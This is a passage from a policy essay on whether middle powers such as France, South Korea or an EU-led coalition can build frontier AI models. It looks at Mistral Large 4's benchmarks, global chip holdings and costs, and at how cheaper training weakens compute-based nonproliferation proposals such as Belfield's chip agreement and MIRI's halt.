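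The American lead was much larger, at least 14 points. Large 4 scored about the same as GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model that cost a sixteenth as much to run. Large 4 was expensive partly because it generated 200 million tokens to complete the index, against a median of 81 million.

Judging by the comparison with DeepSeek, Mistral's Large 4 was perhaps a year behind the frontier when it appeared. CAISI judged the April preview of V4 Pro to be about as good as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. If Large 4 is also about as good as GPT-5, it was about fourteen months behind. The August version of V4 Pro was probably better than the one CAISI tested, which would make the lag shorter. But DeepSeek did worse on CAISI's private tests than on public ones, and Mistral might too, which would make the lag longer.

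With that lag, France meets the test of a late match. Large 4 is almost certainly well beyond R1 and o1, the models that set off the debate, because V4 Pro already was. A middle power reached that level in less than two years. There is no sign yet that France has matched the moving frontier even once, and one good model is not enough to tell whether Mistral will follow it at a steady distance. Mistral's previous flagship, Large 3, was much weaker for its time. Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Mistral Large 3* rates that model, which answers without first reasoning in steps, as below average in intelligence.

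Mistral continued to train Large 4 during the preview, and Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reported in October that the downloadable version should do even better. Mistral released the weights on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* later gave the new version 26 and the preview 25 on index 5.0.1, which produces lower scores than 4.3.2. Efficiency improved more, with the time per task falling from 39.6 minutes to 20 and the cost from $4.21 to $2.06. Mistral's Medium 3.5 scored 5 on the same index, far below either version of Large 4.

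Large 4's abilities are uneven. It scored 22.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, compared with 38.9% for GLM-5.3 and 59.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Large 4 was also behind on agentic programming, but it was slightly ahead of Astra on a test of financial analysis and scored 15.8% to Astra's 5.4% on a test of legal work.

Large 4's best-known result is in cybersecurity, where it scored 82% on CyberGym-E2E, which Mistral calls the highest score of any model. But Astra got 0% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 1% because both declined tasks on safety grounds. Astra beat Large 4 on the other two tests in the same cyber index, by 63% to 51% and 37% to 16%. Mistral's record on CyberGym therefore owes much to the restrictions American companies place on their models.

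### What Mistral did differently, and what it lacked

Mistral credits reinforcement learning for most of the improvement. Its researchers built a system that generates hundreds of thousands of sandboxes, closed environments in which the model practises mathematics, programming or finding security flaws. Journal du Net quotes the team as saying it had never seen such spectacular progress on every measure. Mistral used the same method as DeepSeek did for R1, but on a much larger scale and with a wider range of tasks, including the software work that DeepSeek had mostly skipped.

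The company also claims to have relied on distillation much less than its competitors. If so, Large 4 is better evidence of independent ability than a model trained to copy the answers of Claude or GPT. Less distillation might also explain part of the gap to the Chinese models, since Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese developers of distilling Claude. Outsiders cannot check the company's claim or Anthropic's without the training data.

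Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president for science, attributes the remaining gap to computing power. He told Journal du Net that Mistral thinks it has mastered the rest of the recipe. Guillaume Lample, a Mistral co-founder, says most Chinese laboratories have two to three times as many chips as Mistral, and the largest competitors have between several hundred thousand and a million.

By the lag formula, a developer with a half to a third of the leaders' compute would be only two to three months behind, if the leaders' compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency tenfold. On the same assumptions, a developer with a hundredth of their compute would be about fourteen months behind, which is close to Large 4's apparent distance from the American frontier. The agreement is partly luck, because both numbers are rough and Lample compared his training cluster with what may be his rivals' entire stock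 of compute. Still, Mistral's explanation fits the evidence better for the American models than for Xiaomi's.

Chips can take more than a year to arrive after a company raises the money for them. Mistral bought the chips for Large 4 with its second major round of funding. In October 2026 it was still waiting for those it had paid for from the third, which closed in September 2025. It then raised another €3 billion in a round led by Samsung Electronics. Mistral plans to install 18,000 Grace Blackwell chips and eventually wants a gigawatt of computing to share between research and customers, a hundred times the 10 megawatts used for Large 4. Lample admitted that a lack of compute had made it hard to release models more often.

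Investment only partly explains which countries are ahead in AI. Private investors put $109.1 billion into American AI in 2024, $9.3 billion into Chinese AI and $4.5 billion into British AI, according to Chatham House. Britain attracted about half as much as China but has no general-purpose model comparable to Zhipu's or DeepSeek's. The Chinese total leaves out much of what companies such as Alibaba spend from their own revenue, so the real gap between China and Britain is larger. Britain also lost its strongest laboratory when Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for around $500 million. Chatham House considers it unrealistic for smaller countries to match China's supply of home-grown researchers or American pay.

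### Models adapted from foreign ones

Some national models are foreign open-weight models that a local developer has trained further on local text and released under a new name. This takes a small fraction of the cost of training a model from scratch, and the new model keeps most of the original's abilities. The result can be very useful, but a high score mainly reflects the quality of the foreign model, and the developer depends on the foreign supplier to release a better base model.

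K2 Think, which an Emirati university announced in September 2025 as a leading reasoning model, was built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. Sarvam-M, released by the Indian company Sarvam in May 2025, was built on Mistral Small. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI, which Chatham House cites as a model "built by Indonesians for Indonesians", was built on models from Meta and Google. In Japan, users who opened the files of Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026 found DeepSeek-V3's architecture named in its configuration. The Emirati and Indian developers have since trained their own models, K2-V2 and Sarvam 105B, so adapting other developers' models may have been a way to learn.

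South Korea had the sharpest dispute, because its contest required original models. On 1 January 2026 the head of Sionic AI, another Korean company, accused Upstage of deriving Solar Open from Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. As evidence, he cited a similarity of more than 96% between certain parameters that rescale the signals between layers in the two models. In most models, these parameters all start at the same value and usually stay positive, so they look alike even in unrelated models. Upstage publicly showed its training records the next day, and its accuser apologised for being hasty.

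Naver's model contained an image-processing component with weights taken from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver argued that this was a standard part and that the language model itself was its own. The ministry disagreed, and in mid-January it eliminated Naver for failing the originality requirement. It also eliminated NC AI because of its scores, while LG, SK Telecom and Upstage continued.

LG had the highest marks in that round. On the version of the Intelligence Index in use that month, its model K-EXAONE scored 32, compared with 42 for Zhipu's GLM-4.7 and about 50 for GPT-5.2. That is under two thirds of the leader's score, far short of the 95% of the leaders' performance that the government had asked for. The teams had worked for only about five months, and LG had used less than half as much compute as DeepSeek used for V3, so the result is little evidence of what Korea could do with the 30,000 chips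 it had planned to buy.

Training from scratch is also a matter of degree. Mistral trained Large 3's weights itself, but the model's architecture is nearly the same as DeepSeek V3's, with half as many experts, each twice as large. DeepSeek's publications helped a middle power here, as The Diplomat had predicted. Every model in this comparison also relied on American-designed chips for training or on research from American companies. Chatham House thinks it unlikely that middle powers can develop national models without outside help.

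### What the projects were for

It would be unfair to judge all these models by their distance from GPT-6 Astra. Chatham House reviewed national AI strategies and concluded that only the United States and China seek to dominate the frontier. Other governments wanted better public services, economic growth, protection from foreign laws, or models that know their languages. The European Union funds OpenEuroLLM for its many languages, and Spain's Alia works in Catalan, Valencian, Galician and Basque. Apertus, from EPFL and ETH Zurich, succeeded in its aim of being a model that anyone can audit and that respects the wishes of website owners.

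A somewhat weaker model may be better for such purposes. Lample said that some of Mistral's customers had little or no access to closed American models and so could not use them to defend themselves against cyberattacks. These customers can run Large 4 on their own machines without limits, and no supplier can withdraw it once copies are all over the internet. However, News.at notes that anyone who wants to offer Large 4 as a service to others needs a separate commercial licence.

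Mistral also offers its customers a Chinese open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, according to Artificial Analysis. If even France's national champion finds such a model worth selling, governments that mainly want good AI for their hospitals and tax offices have little reason to pay to train a frontier model.

The developers of Apertus, LLM-jp and Sarvam had modest means and mostly local aims, so their models' scores cannot show what Switzerland, Japan or India could build with ten times the money and a different goal. This reasoning applies less to South Korea, which set an explicit target near the frontier, and to Mistral, which markets Large 4 as advancing open-weight performance and surpassing closed frontier models in some tasks. Even these two had small budgets by American standards. Mistral's €3 billion funding round is less than 1% of the $500 billion that the American Stargate project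 announced in 2025 for computing.

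## Whether an all-out or joint effort could reach the frontier

No middle power has spent as much on AI as a leading American company, so existing national models are weak evidence of what a government could do with an all-out effort. Rich middle powers have, or could get, the money, the electricity and many of the researchers. They are short of chips and of people who have managed very large training runs. Several of them working together could probably build models no more than a year behind the frontier. Matching the frontier would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and the project would depend on chips that the United States could refuse to sell.

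### Who has the chips

The United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). For October 2025, the paper lists 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 members (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan).

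These counts come from an Epoch AI dataset that has since been retired. Epoch AI estimated that it covered only 10–20% of the performance of the world's GPU clusters in March 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so the three counts add up to about 8% of it. Epoch AI still thought the split between countries was broadly right. If so, the six countries actually had between 400,000 and a million H100-equivalents, and the United States had nearly fourteen times as many.

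China's count is probably the least reliable. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat Epoch AI's Chinese figures as lower bounds because the figures include only verified systems. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents by two different methods, which is twelve times the number in the dataset. However, ChinaTalk is confident only that its estimate is right to within a factor of ten.

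Newer estimates based on customs records show an even larger American lead over China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves 18% for everyone else. The American share of each year's new supply was 60–63% until 2024 and reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts Europe's share at about 5%, down from 6–7% in early 2025.

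Individual companies now use more computing power than most countries contain. The company figures in this table are median estimates for December 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Holder | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| World | 17.1 million | Stanford HAI |
| China | about 2.8 million | ChinaTalk, including chips rented abroad |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Epoch AI |
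| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Epoch AI |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Epoch AI |
| Europe | roughly 0.9 million | 5% of the world total |
| SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok | 0.62 million | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek's cluster for V3 | about 2,000 | DeepSeek |

Europe's figure overstates its position because it counts chips by location. Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, and many of their data centres are abroad. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can use many large systems remotely, so a cluster's location does not show who benefits from it. For example, Epoch AI lists American companies and the Emirati firm G42 as the users of a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest site planned outside the United States.

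### More chips than DeepSeek, but no frontier model

Many states have more chips than DeepSeek used to train V3. Germany's public supercomputer JUPITER has 24,000 GPUs, nearly twelve times as many. If they ran as fast as DeepSeek's H800s, JUPITER could repeat V3's training in five days. It could also complete the final training run of GPT-5, one of the best models of 2025, in a little over three months, if Epoch AI's speculative estimate of that run's size is right. A run the size of Grok 4's would take two years.

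Nobody has done this, partly because JUPITER serves science in general, so an AI team is unlikely to get the whole machine for three months. A more important reason is that the final training run is a small part of the work. OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between serving users and research and development, according to Epoch AI, and in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments. Half of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 870,000 H100s, or about 36 JUPITERs.

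Even a very large stock of chips wouldn't guarantee a government a frontier model. Meta's laboratory had about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than all of Europe by this rough count. Yet Abecassis and colleagues say that Meta appears to have struggled to reach the frontier, partly because it lacked enough leading researchers. SpaceXAI rents some of its capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google.

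### What else a frontier programme needs

A country also needs money, and more of it every year. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its budget for 2025. If research and training again account for half of that, matching OpenAI's research would cost a state $25 billion this year, which is less than 1% of France's annual output of over $3 trillion. But if OpenAI's budget kept tripling, matching its research in 2028 would cost $225 billion, or about 7% of French output. Abecassis and colleagues say that no middle power could sustain a frontier programme alone without something like a war economy, which would be true within two years at that rate of growth.

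China can draw on private money for frontier AI. Abecassis and colleagues write that China spent nearly $100 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, while American companies spent more than $300 billion. In *The Moonshot*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht (2026) argues that middle powers' capital markets are too shallow, so their governments would have to pay.

Electricity is less of an obstacle than the size of the data centres suggests. Europe 2031 expects Europe to have about two gigawatts of AI data centres by the end of 2026, about as much as OpenAI alone was using a year earlier, and almost 21 gigawatts by 2031 if companies build most of what they have announced. It also points to disused industrial sites in Germany and Poland that already have gigawatt-scale grid connections. Announced projects in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil add up to nearly 24 gigawatts.

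High energy prices matter less than slow construction. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calculated that doubling the price of electricity would cost an American data centre less than a one-year delay would, because most of the money goes on computing equipment, which costs about the same everywhere. A middle power that approves sites and grid connections quickly could therefore make up for much of China's advantage in generating capacity.

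Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers on Google Scholar either come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. They infer that middle powers could "call home" many of them. The count includes people who grew up in France or India and now work in California, so it can be consistent with the investor Anirudh Suri's statement in Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* that the United States and China have nearly 70% of the world's top AI researchers. It shows where researchers might have ties but doesn't measure how many would leave. Citations also favour those who published influential papers years ago, and a frontier laboratory needs many engineers who have published little.

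Experience with large training runs is even scarcer. By 2025 several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, had each trained a series of strong models. Among companies in the middle powers, only Mistral has since come close to that record. The leading companies guard what they learn as trade secrets, so a newcomer can't learn it all from papers.

A government could instead try to attract an existing laboratory. In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, Leicht considers what would happen if Anthropic moved to Europe. He thinks Washington could quickly restrict the company's use of American data centres, and that the company would need investment on a scale that is easier to find in the United States. A company that moved would bring its experience but might lose the chips and money it needs to apply that experience.

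Middle powers such as France and Japan have a clear advantage over China because they are allowed to buy the newest Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of the country's total. It also estimates that Huawei, China's main alternative supplier, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

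An order for advanced chips may not arrive soon, and permission to buy them can change. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* explains that Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC ration their output rather than raise prices until demand falls, so a government can't get chips sooner just by paying more. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider who owns their digital infrastructure* (2025) noted that India, Singapore and Malaysia faced possible caps on American chips in 2025 until Washington moved to rethink the rule. China's own chip industry is weak, but the United States cannot shut it down. Middle powers have no equivalent of Huawei, although South Korea makes much of the memory that Nvidia needs and a Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

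### The case for a joint project

Abecassis and colleagues, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, argue that middle powers could overcome these shortages by pooling their resources. They call these countries "AI bridge powers" and propose a partnership with a few central laboratories, shared funding and managers who can act without lengthy negotiations among governments. The proposal is modeled partly on the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus.

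The economic argument for a joint effort is sound. Training a model costs the same whether one country uses it or twenty, so sharing that cost saves every member money. The cost of running the model grows with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use. Most training text is public, but companies pay a lot for examples written or checked by experts, and a partnership would have to buy these only once.

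For chips, the proposal relies mainly on European plans. The EU has AI Factories, which give companies and researchers access to supercomputers, and wants to build five larger Gigafactories with at least 100,000 advanced chips each by 2027. Abecassis and colleagues value the EU's commitments at more than €20 billion. They think existing and planned capacity is likely to be enough to produce frontier models in the next few years, but that keeping up as the frontier advances would probably take much more investment.

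The lag formula gives a rough idea of how close the Gigafactories could come to the frontier. If all 500,000 chips were as fast as Nvidia's Blackwell, they would be worth about 1.25 million H100-equivalents, less than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. If OpenAI triples its stock in both 2026 and 2027 and uses half of it for research, it would have about six times as much research compute as the partnership, even if the partnership uses all of its chips for research. If the leader's compute triples each year, the partnership would be about six months behind with tenfold yearly efficiency gains, and ten months behind with threefold gains.

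That would be a respectable result, similar to China's lag in 2026. But the calculation assumes that the EU finishes all five sites on time, that governments hand them over to one project and that a new organisation works as efficiently as OpenAI.

Abecassis and colleagues argue that a partnership need not match American spending, citing DeepSeek and Mistral, which they say achieved performance "below but comparable to frontier models" for less money. DeepSeek supports that claim, but it is not evidence that a partnership could reach the frontier. By 2026, both companies were complaining of too little computing power.

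They also consider whether a middle power could take the much cheaper route of following the leaders at a distance or using open-weight models. They reject this as a long-term plan, partly because the United States and China may stop companies from releasing the strongest models once those models become dangerous enough. A follower would also miss the profits that pay for the next generation of models.

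### Projected costs and actual spending

Abecassis and colleagues estimated the cost by extending past trends. They started from $480 million for training Grok 4 and $3 billion for the hardware behind Grok 3, and assumed that the cost of the leading training run would grow 2.4-fold a year and that of the leading cluster 1.9-fold. The last column below applies the same growth to a starting point of $7 billion, the minimum cost of a leading supercomputer with 200,000 chips according to NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*, which cites a 2025 analysis.

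| Year | Leading training run | Leading cluster | Cluster, starting from $7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3.0 billion | $7 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion | $13 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion | $25 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion | $48 billion |

The higher starting point fits 2026 better. Epoch AI's dataset includes a cluster near Atlanta that OpenAI and Microsoft planned for that year, with some 300,000 Blackwell chips and hardware costing about $13 billion, more than twice the projected $5.7 billion. Epoch AI inferred the approximate chip count and cost from the site's planned power supply, but rounding doesn't explain a gap that large. If costs keep growing at the assumed rate, a leading cluster in 2028 will cost nearly $50 billion.

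The projection for training runs is harder to check, because the leading companies don't publish their costs. It was lower than some insiders expected. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that Dario Amodei anticipated runs costing $5–10 billion by 2026, at least four times their own figure for that year. They also warn that their figures are not annual budgets, since a leading laboratory may carry out several such projects a year.

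That warning matters more than the error in the starting point. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, more than seven times the projected cost of that year's leading training run and leading cluster combined. Much of that money pays for serving customers, which a partnership could leave to its members, but even half of the $50 billion would exceed the total of all the European commitments that Abecassis and colleagues list. According to Epoch AI, worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year. The projected costs make one frontier model look affordable for a group of rich countries, but they are a poor guide to the cost of a lasting programme.

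### Leicht's coalition and American pressure

Leicht estimated that reaching the frontier would cost about $500 billion over four years, plus $100 billion for every six months of delay, according to Tom Reed, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours. That is $125 billion a year, two and a half times OpenAI's compute budget for 2026. It would be about half a percent of the combined annual output of the EU, Canada and Australia, so these countries could afford it if their voters agreed. The four-year total is about twenty times what the EU has committed to its AI infrastructure.

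Leicht wrote *The Moonshot* in June 2026, days after the US government used export controls to cut foreigners off from Anthropic's Fable 5. He had advised governments to negotiate for access to American models, and he still preferred that. But he argued that if the best models bring decisive power and the United States can't be trusted to share them, a country that wants real independence has to build its own with methods that already work. He expected some readers to take the essay as a plan and others as proof that the plan is absurd.

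Leicht thinks the most likely members of a joint effort are the EU, Canada and Australia. The EU has the largest economy of the three but lacks a frontier laboratory and enough compute. Canada has researchers, and both Canada and Australia could host data centres. Britain, Japan and South Korea would add talent, money and important parts of the chip supply chain, but Leicht doubts they would reliably join because they depend on the United States for security.

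He also expects Washington to break up the coalition by making offers to its members one at a time. It could promise Britain, for example, large investments in data centres and a broad exemption from export controls. Suri makes a similar point about trade, noting that countries sought individual deals over American tariffs. Leicht proposes that members commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance, so that they would lose more by leaving. A government that expects an attractive American offer may be reluctant to make such a commitment, but without one the other members would be relying on it to stay, with tens of billions of dollars at risk.

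Abecassis and colleagues pay much less attention to this danger. They recommend that the partnership avoid renting foreign data centres, since a foreign government could cut off access. Yet they mention only in the notes that sufficient compute in practice means American GPUs, and that their plan assumes continued access to them. The United States would have to sell its allies hundreds of thousands of chips for a project meant to make them less dependent on it. It might do so, because the sales are profitable and a refusal would push allies towards Chinese suppliers. Chips bought before any ban would keep working, so members would be wise to buy early.

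The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, called Leicht's essay the best thing written on the subject but warned that it could become a case for doing nothing. The concern is fair because Leicht sees little value in half-measures. Abecassis and colleagues note that even a partnership that missed the frontier would leave its members with data centres, trained staff and useful models. Leicht's standard is right for a state that wants to be safe from any American cut-off, but it is too strict for one that would settle for a model six months behind.

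Other proposals would cost far less than a frontier programme, but none would give a middle power a frontier model of its own. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, holds that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities individually, but that together they can still preserve "meaningful technological agency", chiefly a choice between the two suppliers. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, also recommends partnerships built on complementary strengths and describes full independence in AI as unattainable. Suri suggests that India, France and Japan start with a shared reserve of computing power for their researchers and startups. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht proposed that countries host data centres for the American laboratories in return for guaranteed access to their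 models.

### Betting on another technology

In *Capability club*, published before India's AI summit in February 2026, the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, suggests a cheaper way to the frontier. The EU and other middle powers would jointly fund research into alternatives to today's language models, such as physical intelligence, meaning AI that can act in the world through robots. If current methods are about to reach their limits, as some experts believe, the leaders' huge investments would lose much of their value and everyone would start closer together. ECFR adds that even if this prediction is wrong, the research might produce algorithms that make frontier AI cheaper. France and Germany had already announced a Frontier AI Initiative of this kind in November 2025, with the support of 30 leading researchers.

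ECFR concedes that new approaches would still improve with scale, so it wants middle powers to pool their computing power as well. But a breakthrough would help them catch up only while the leaders lacked it, and it would be hard to keep secret in a project that includes many governments and universities. Leicht is dismissive of such research programmes, which he expects to produce results only after American companies have deployed far more powerful systems. The leaders' continued progress in 2026 supports him, though it does not rule out a later slowdown. Such research is cheap enough to be worth funding as part of a larger effort, but relying on it instead of buying chips would be a gamble, because it would work only if the leaders were pursuing the wrong approach and were slow to notice.

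Slower growth in computing power would help middle powers more reliably, and it doesn't require a new technology. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, which cannot continue once they use most of the supply. Europe 2031 forecasts that yearly growth in global AI compute will fall from about 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold by 2031, because the machines that print advanced chips are in short supply. A coalition that kept buying chips through the slowdown could gradually close the gap. But Abecassis and colleagues warn that by then the leading models may do AI research as well as the best human experts. The companies that own those models could then pull further ahead without adding chips any faster.

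## What cheaper training does to a compute-based nonproliferation bargain

Withholding chips can keep a state behind the frontier for as long as the leaders keep adding compute. It is much less useful for stopping the spread of a fixed, dangerous capability, because reproducing that capability takes less compute every year. DeepSeek did not make chips harder to count or withhold, so governments could still start a bargain that relies on them. But at published rates of progress, developers under a strict compute limit could match today's best models within about one and a half to six years, unless governments also slowed the research that reduces the compute needed for training.

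### Why the bargain rests on chips

Chips are easier for governments to control than ideas or trained models. A government can't count researchers' ideas, and anyone with a trained model can copy it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why chips are easier to control: large training runs need buildings and power that outsiders can detect, sellers can refuse particular buyers, and inspectors can measure computing by the number of operations.

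TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, ASML alone builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and only three companies produce the fast memory that AI chips need (Koopmanschap and Barten 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares this with the nuclear trade, where each dual-use product under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He adds that the most advanced AI chips are fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so controls could leave phones and laptops unaffected. These AI chips are also hard to stockpile, because a new generation soon makes them obsolete.

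The comparison between compute and nuclear material becomes less accurate over time. A bomb needs about as much enriched uranium as it did decades ago, but the compute needed for a given AI capability falls by two thirds every year, even by the slower estimates of algorithmic progress.

### Belfield's chip agreement and MIRI's halt

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would copy a rule of the NPT, whose members may export nuclear material only to states that accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A new International AI Agency would check how each state supervises frontier training, for instance whether developers assess risks before a run and protect their models from theft. Only states that passed could import large numbers of the newest chips.

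Belfield would introduce this in four phases. Chip companies would first give each advanced chip an identity number and report every transfer to a registry. The registry could start with reports from only six firms. In the second phase, auditors would make random checks, and the last recorded holder would be responsible for any missing chip. In the third, manufacturers would add security features, such as a way to verify a chip's location. Members would start withholding chips from states outside the system only in the fourth phase.

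Only a few supplier countries would need to take part, chiefly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield thought the agency would probably begin as a group of American allies without China. A state that joined could still develop frontier AI, but only under supervision.

MIRI's draft goes much further. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt that also binds them. They define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and they expect the halt to last until developers can build such systems safely, potentially for decades. Members could go on using existing models. The draft has four numerical limits:

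| Limit | Rule | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Larger training runs need approval and monitoring | 18 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | No further training of older models beyond this amount | 6 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | No training run beyond this amount | 5 years |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Larger groups of chips must be in declared, monitored sites | – |

The times assume that the chips run at 40% of their rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic:

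16 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 31.6 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP a year.

At that rate, V3's run would take about 16 years. At the third of rated speed that DeepSeek's own chips averaged, it would take 20. Scher and colleagues assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, and get 7.3 days for 10²² FLOP and two years for 10²⁴. On either assumption, someone could secretly reach the monitoring level of 10²² FLOP on a permitted cluster, but reaching the ban at 10²⁴ would take years.

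DeepSeek-R1 would fall just above the ban's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, at about 4 × 10²⁴ by MIRI's count. Scher and colleagues set the limit a little below the compute of V3 because nobody knows how much training compute is dangerous, and they wanted a margin for better algorithms. Most recent national models from middle powers would also have been illegal. Switzerland's Apertus, Mistral's Large 4 and the Korean contest models all exceeded the limit, while India's Sarvam 105B and Japan's LLM-jp-4 stayed below it.

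The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms could keep improving models under a compute limit. Researchers could not work on ways to make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, on training methods that avoid monitored sites, or on better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, could continue. For a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer could use only techniques on an approved list.

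### A moving frontier and a fixed danger

An embargo on a single state shows how efficiency affects the two purposes such a bargain can have. Suppose the best model takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which is Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, and suppliers stop selling chips to a state that already has 10,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips deliver about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, roughly a quarter of the compute used to train the best model. If the leaders' compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, the lag formula implies that the state starts six months behind and is more than two years behind after three years. The embargo therefore becomes more effective each year if its purpose is to keep the state off the frontier.

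Yet after about 15 months, efficiency has improved fourfold, and the same state can train a model as good as the one the leader had when the embargo began. If that model was dangerous and the purpose was to stop others from building one like it, the embargo has failed.

Belfield's agreement suits the first purpose. He projected that a frontier run in 2030 could take 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, tens of millions of H100-equivalents and hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment, which would exclude almost every company. He conceded that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if scaling failed, algorithms improved significantly or distributed training advanced. A slowdown in the leaders' spending would also weaken his proposals, because the target of an embargo would then no longer fall further behind the frontier each year.

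The two purposes require opposite changes to the compute threshold. Belfield expects regulators to raise it over time so that it applies only to the few largest models. Ansari reports that legal researchers have proposed raising the EU AI Act's threshold for extra duties from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. To contain a fixed capability, regulators would have to lower the threshold.

MIRI's halt would also stop the leaders, so everyone still trying to reach the frontier would have a fixed target. The next table shows how many years it would take before a model that now requires 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP could be trained within each of the draft's limits. Matching it with 10²⁴ FLOP requires a 500-fold gain in efficiency, which takes ln 500 / ln e years, where e is the factor by which efficiency grows each year.

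| Yearly gain in efficiency | Within the ban (10²⁴ FLOP) | On 16 H100s in one year (2 × 10²³) | Below monitoring (10²²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.7 years | 7.1 years | 9.8 years |
| 6-fold | 3.5 years | 4.4 years | 6.0 years |
| 10-fold | 2.7 years | 3.4 years | 4.7 years |
| 60-fold | 1.5 years | 1.9 years | 2.6 years |

The argument in MIRI's draft uses the threefold rate, but its lead author, Aaron Scher, has elsewhere put the likely rate for developers catching up at about 20-fold a year. At that rate, the ban would hold for only two years against a model of this size. R1 needs only a fourfold gain, which takes 15 months at the threefold rate and less than six months at the 20-fold rate.

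These times may be too short. Researchers measured the rates of progress while the leading companies were spending heavily on new methods and publishing strong models that others could learn from, and a halt would reduce both. Part of that progress may depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues argued, in which case a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would not get the full benefit. Members that obeyed the list of approved techniques could not use new methods in their larger runs, so the danger would come from violators and from states outside the agreement.

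### Finding the chips that nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten examined which parts of enforcement stop working as dangerous training needs fewer chips. Supervising declared sites remains feasible, because inspectors can have a site switched off if they can't tell what its chips are doing. Tracking new chips also remains feasible while so few factories can make them, and governments could halt production if tracking failed. Enforcement is weakest at finding chips that a state already has but hasn't declared.

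Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power some 10,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, and 80 could reach it in a year. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, about a fifth of the number that satellites can reliably detect. Scher and colleagues expect 10,000 chips in one place to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

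Governments therefore also need sales records, power data, informants and inspections. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking the chips and their suppliers rather than relying on spotting secret buildings. Records can reveal a lot about who owns the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified facilities holding only 15% of the total, partly because it looked only for large ones. Of the chips it could not trace to a company, it attributed 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to other owners, some of them unknown. One percent of those 3.4 million would be enough for sixteen clusters like V3's.

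*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that states might also house AI chips among other computers or in secret military sites. Even an honest government would then struggle to prove that it had declared everything.

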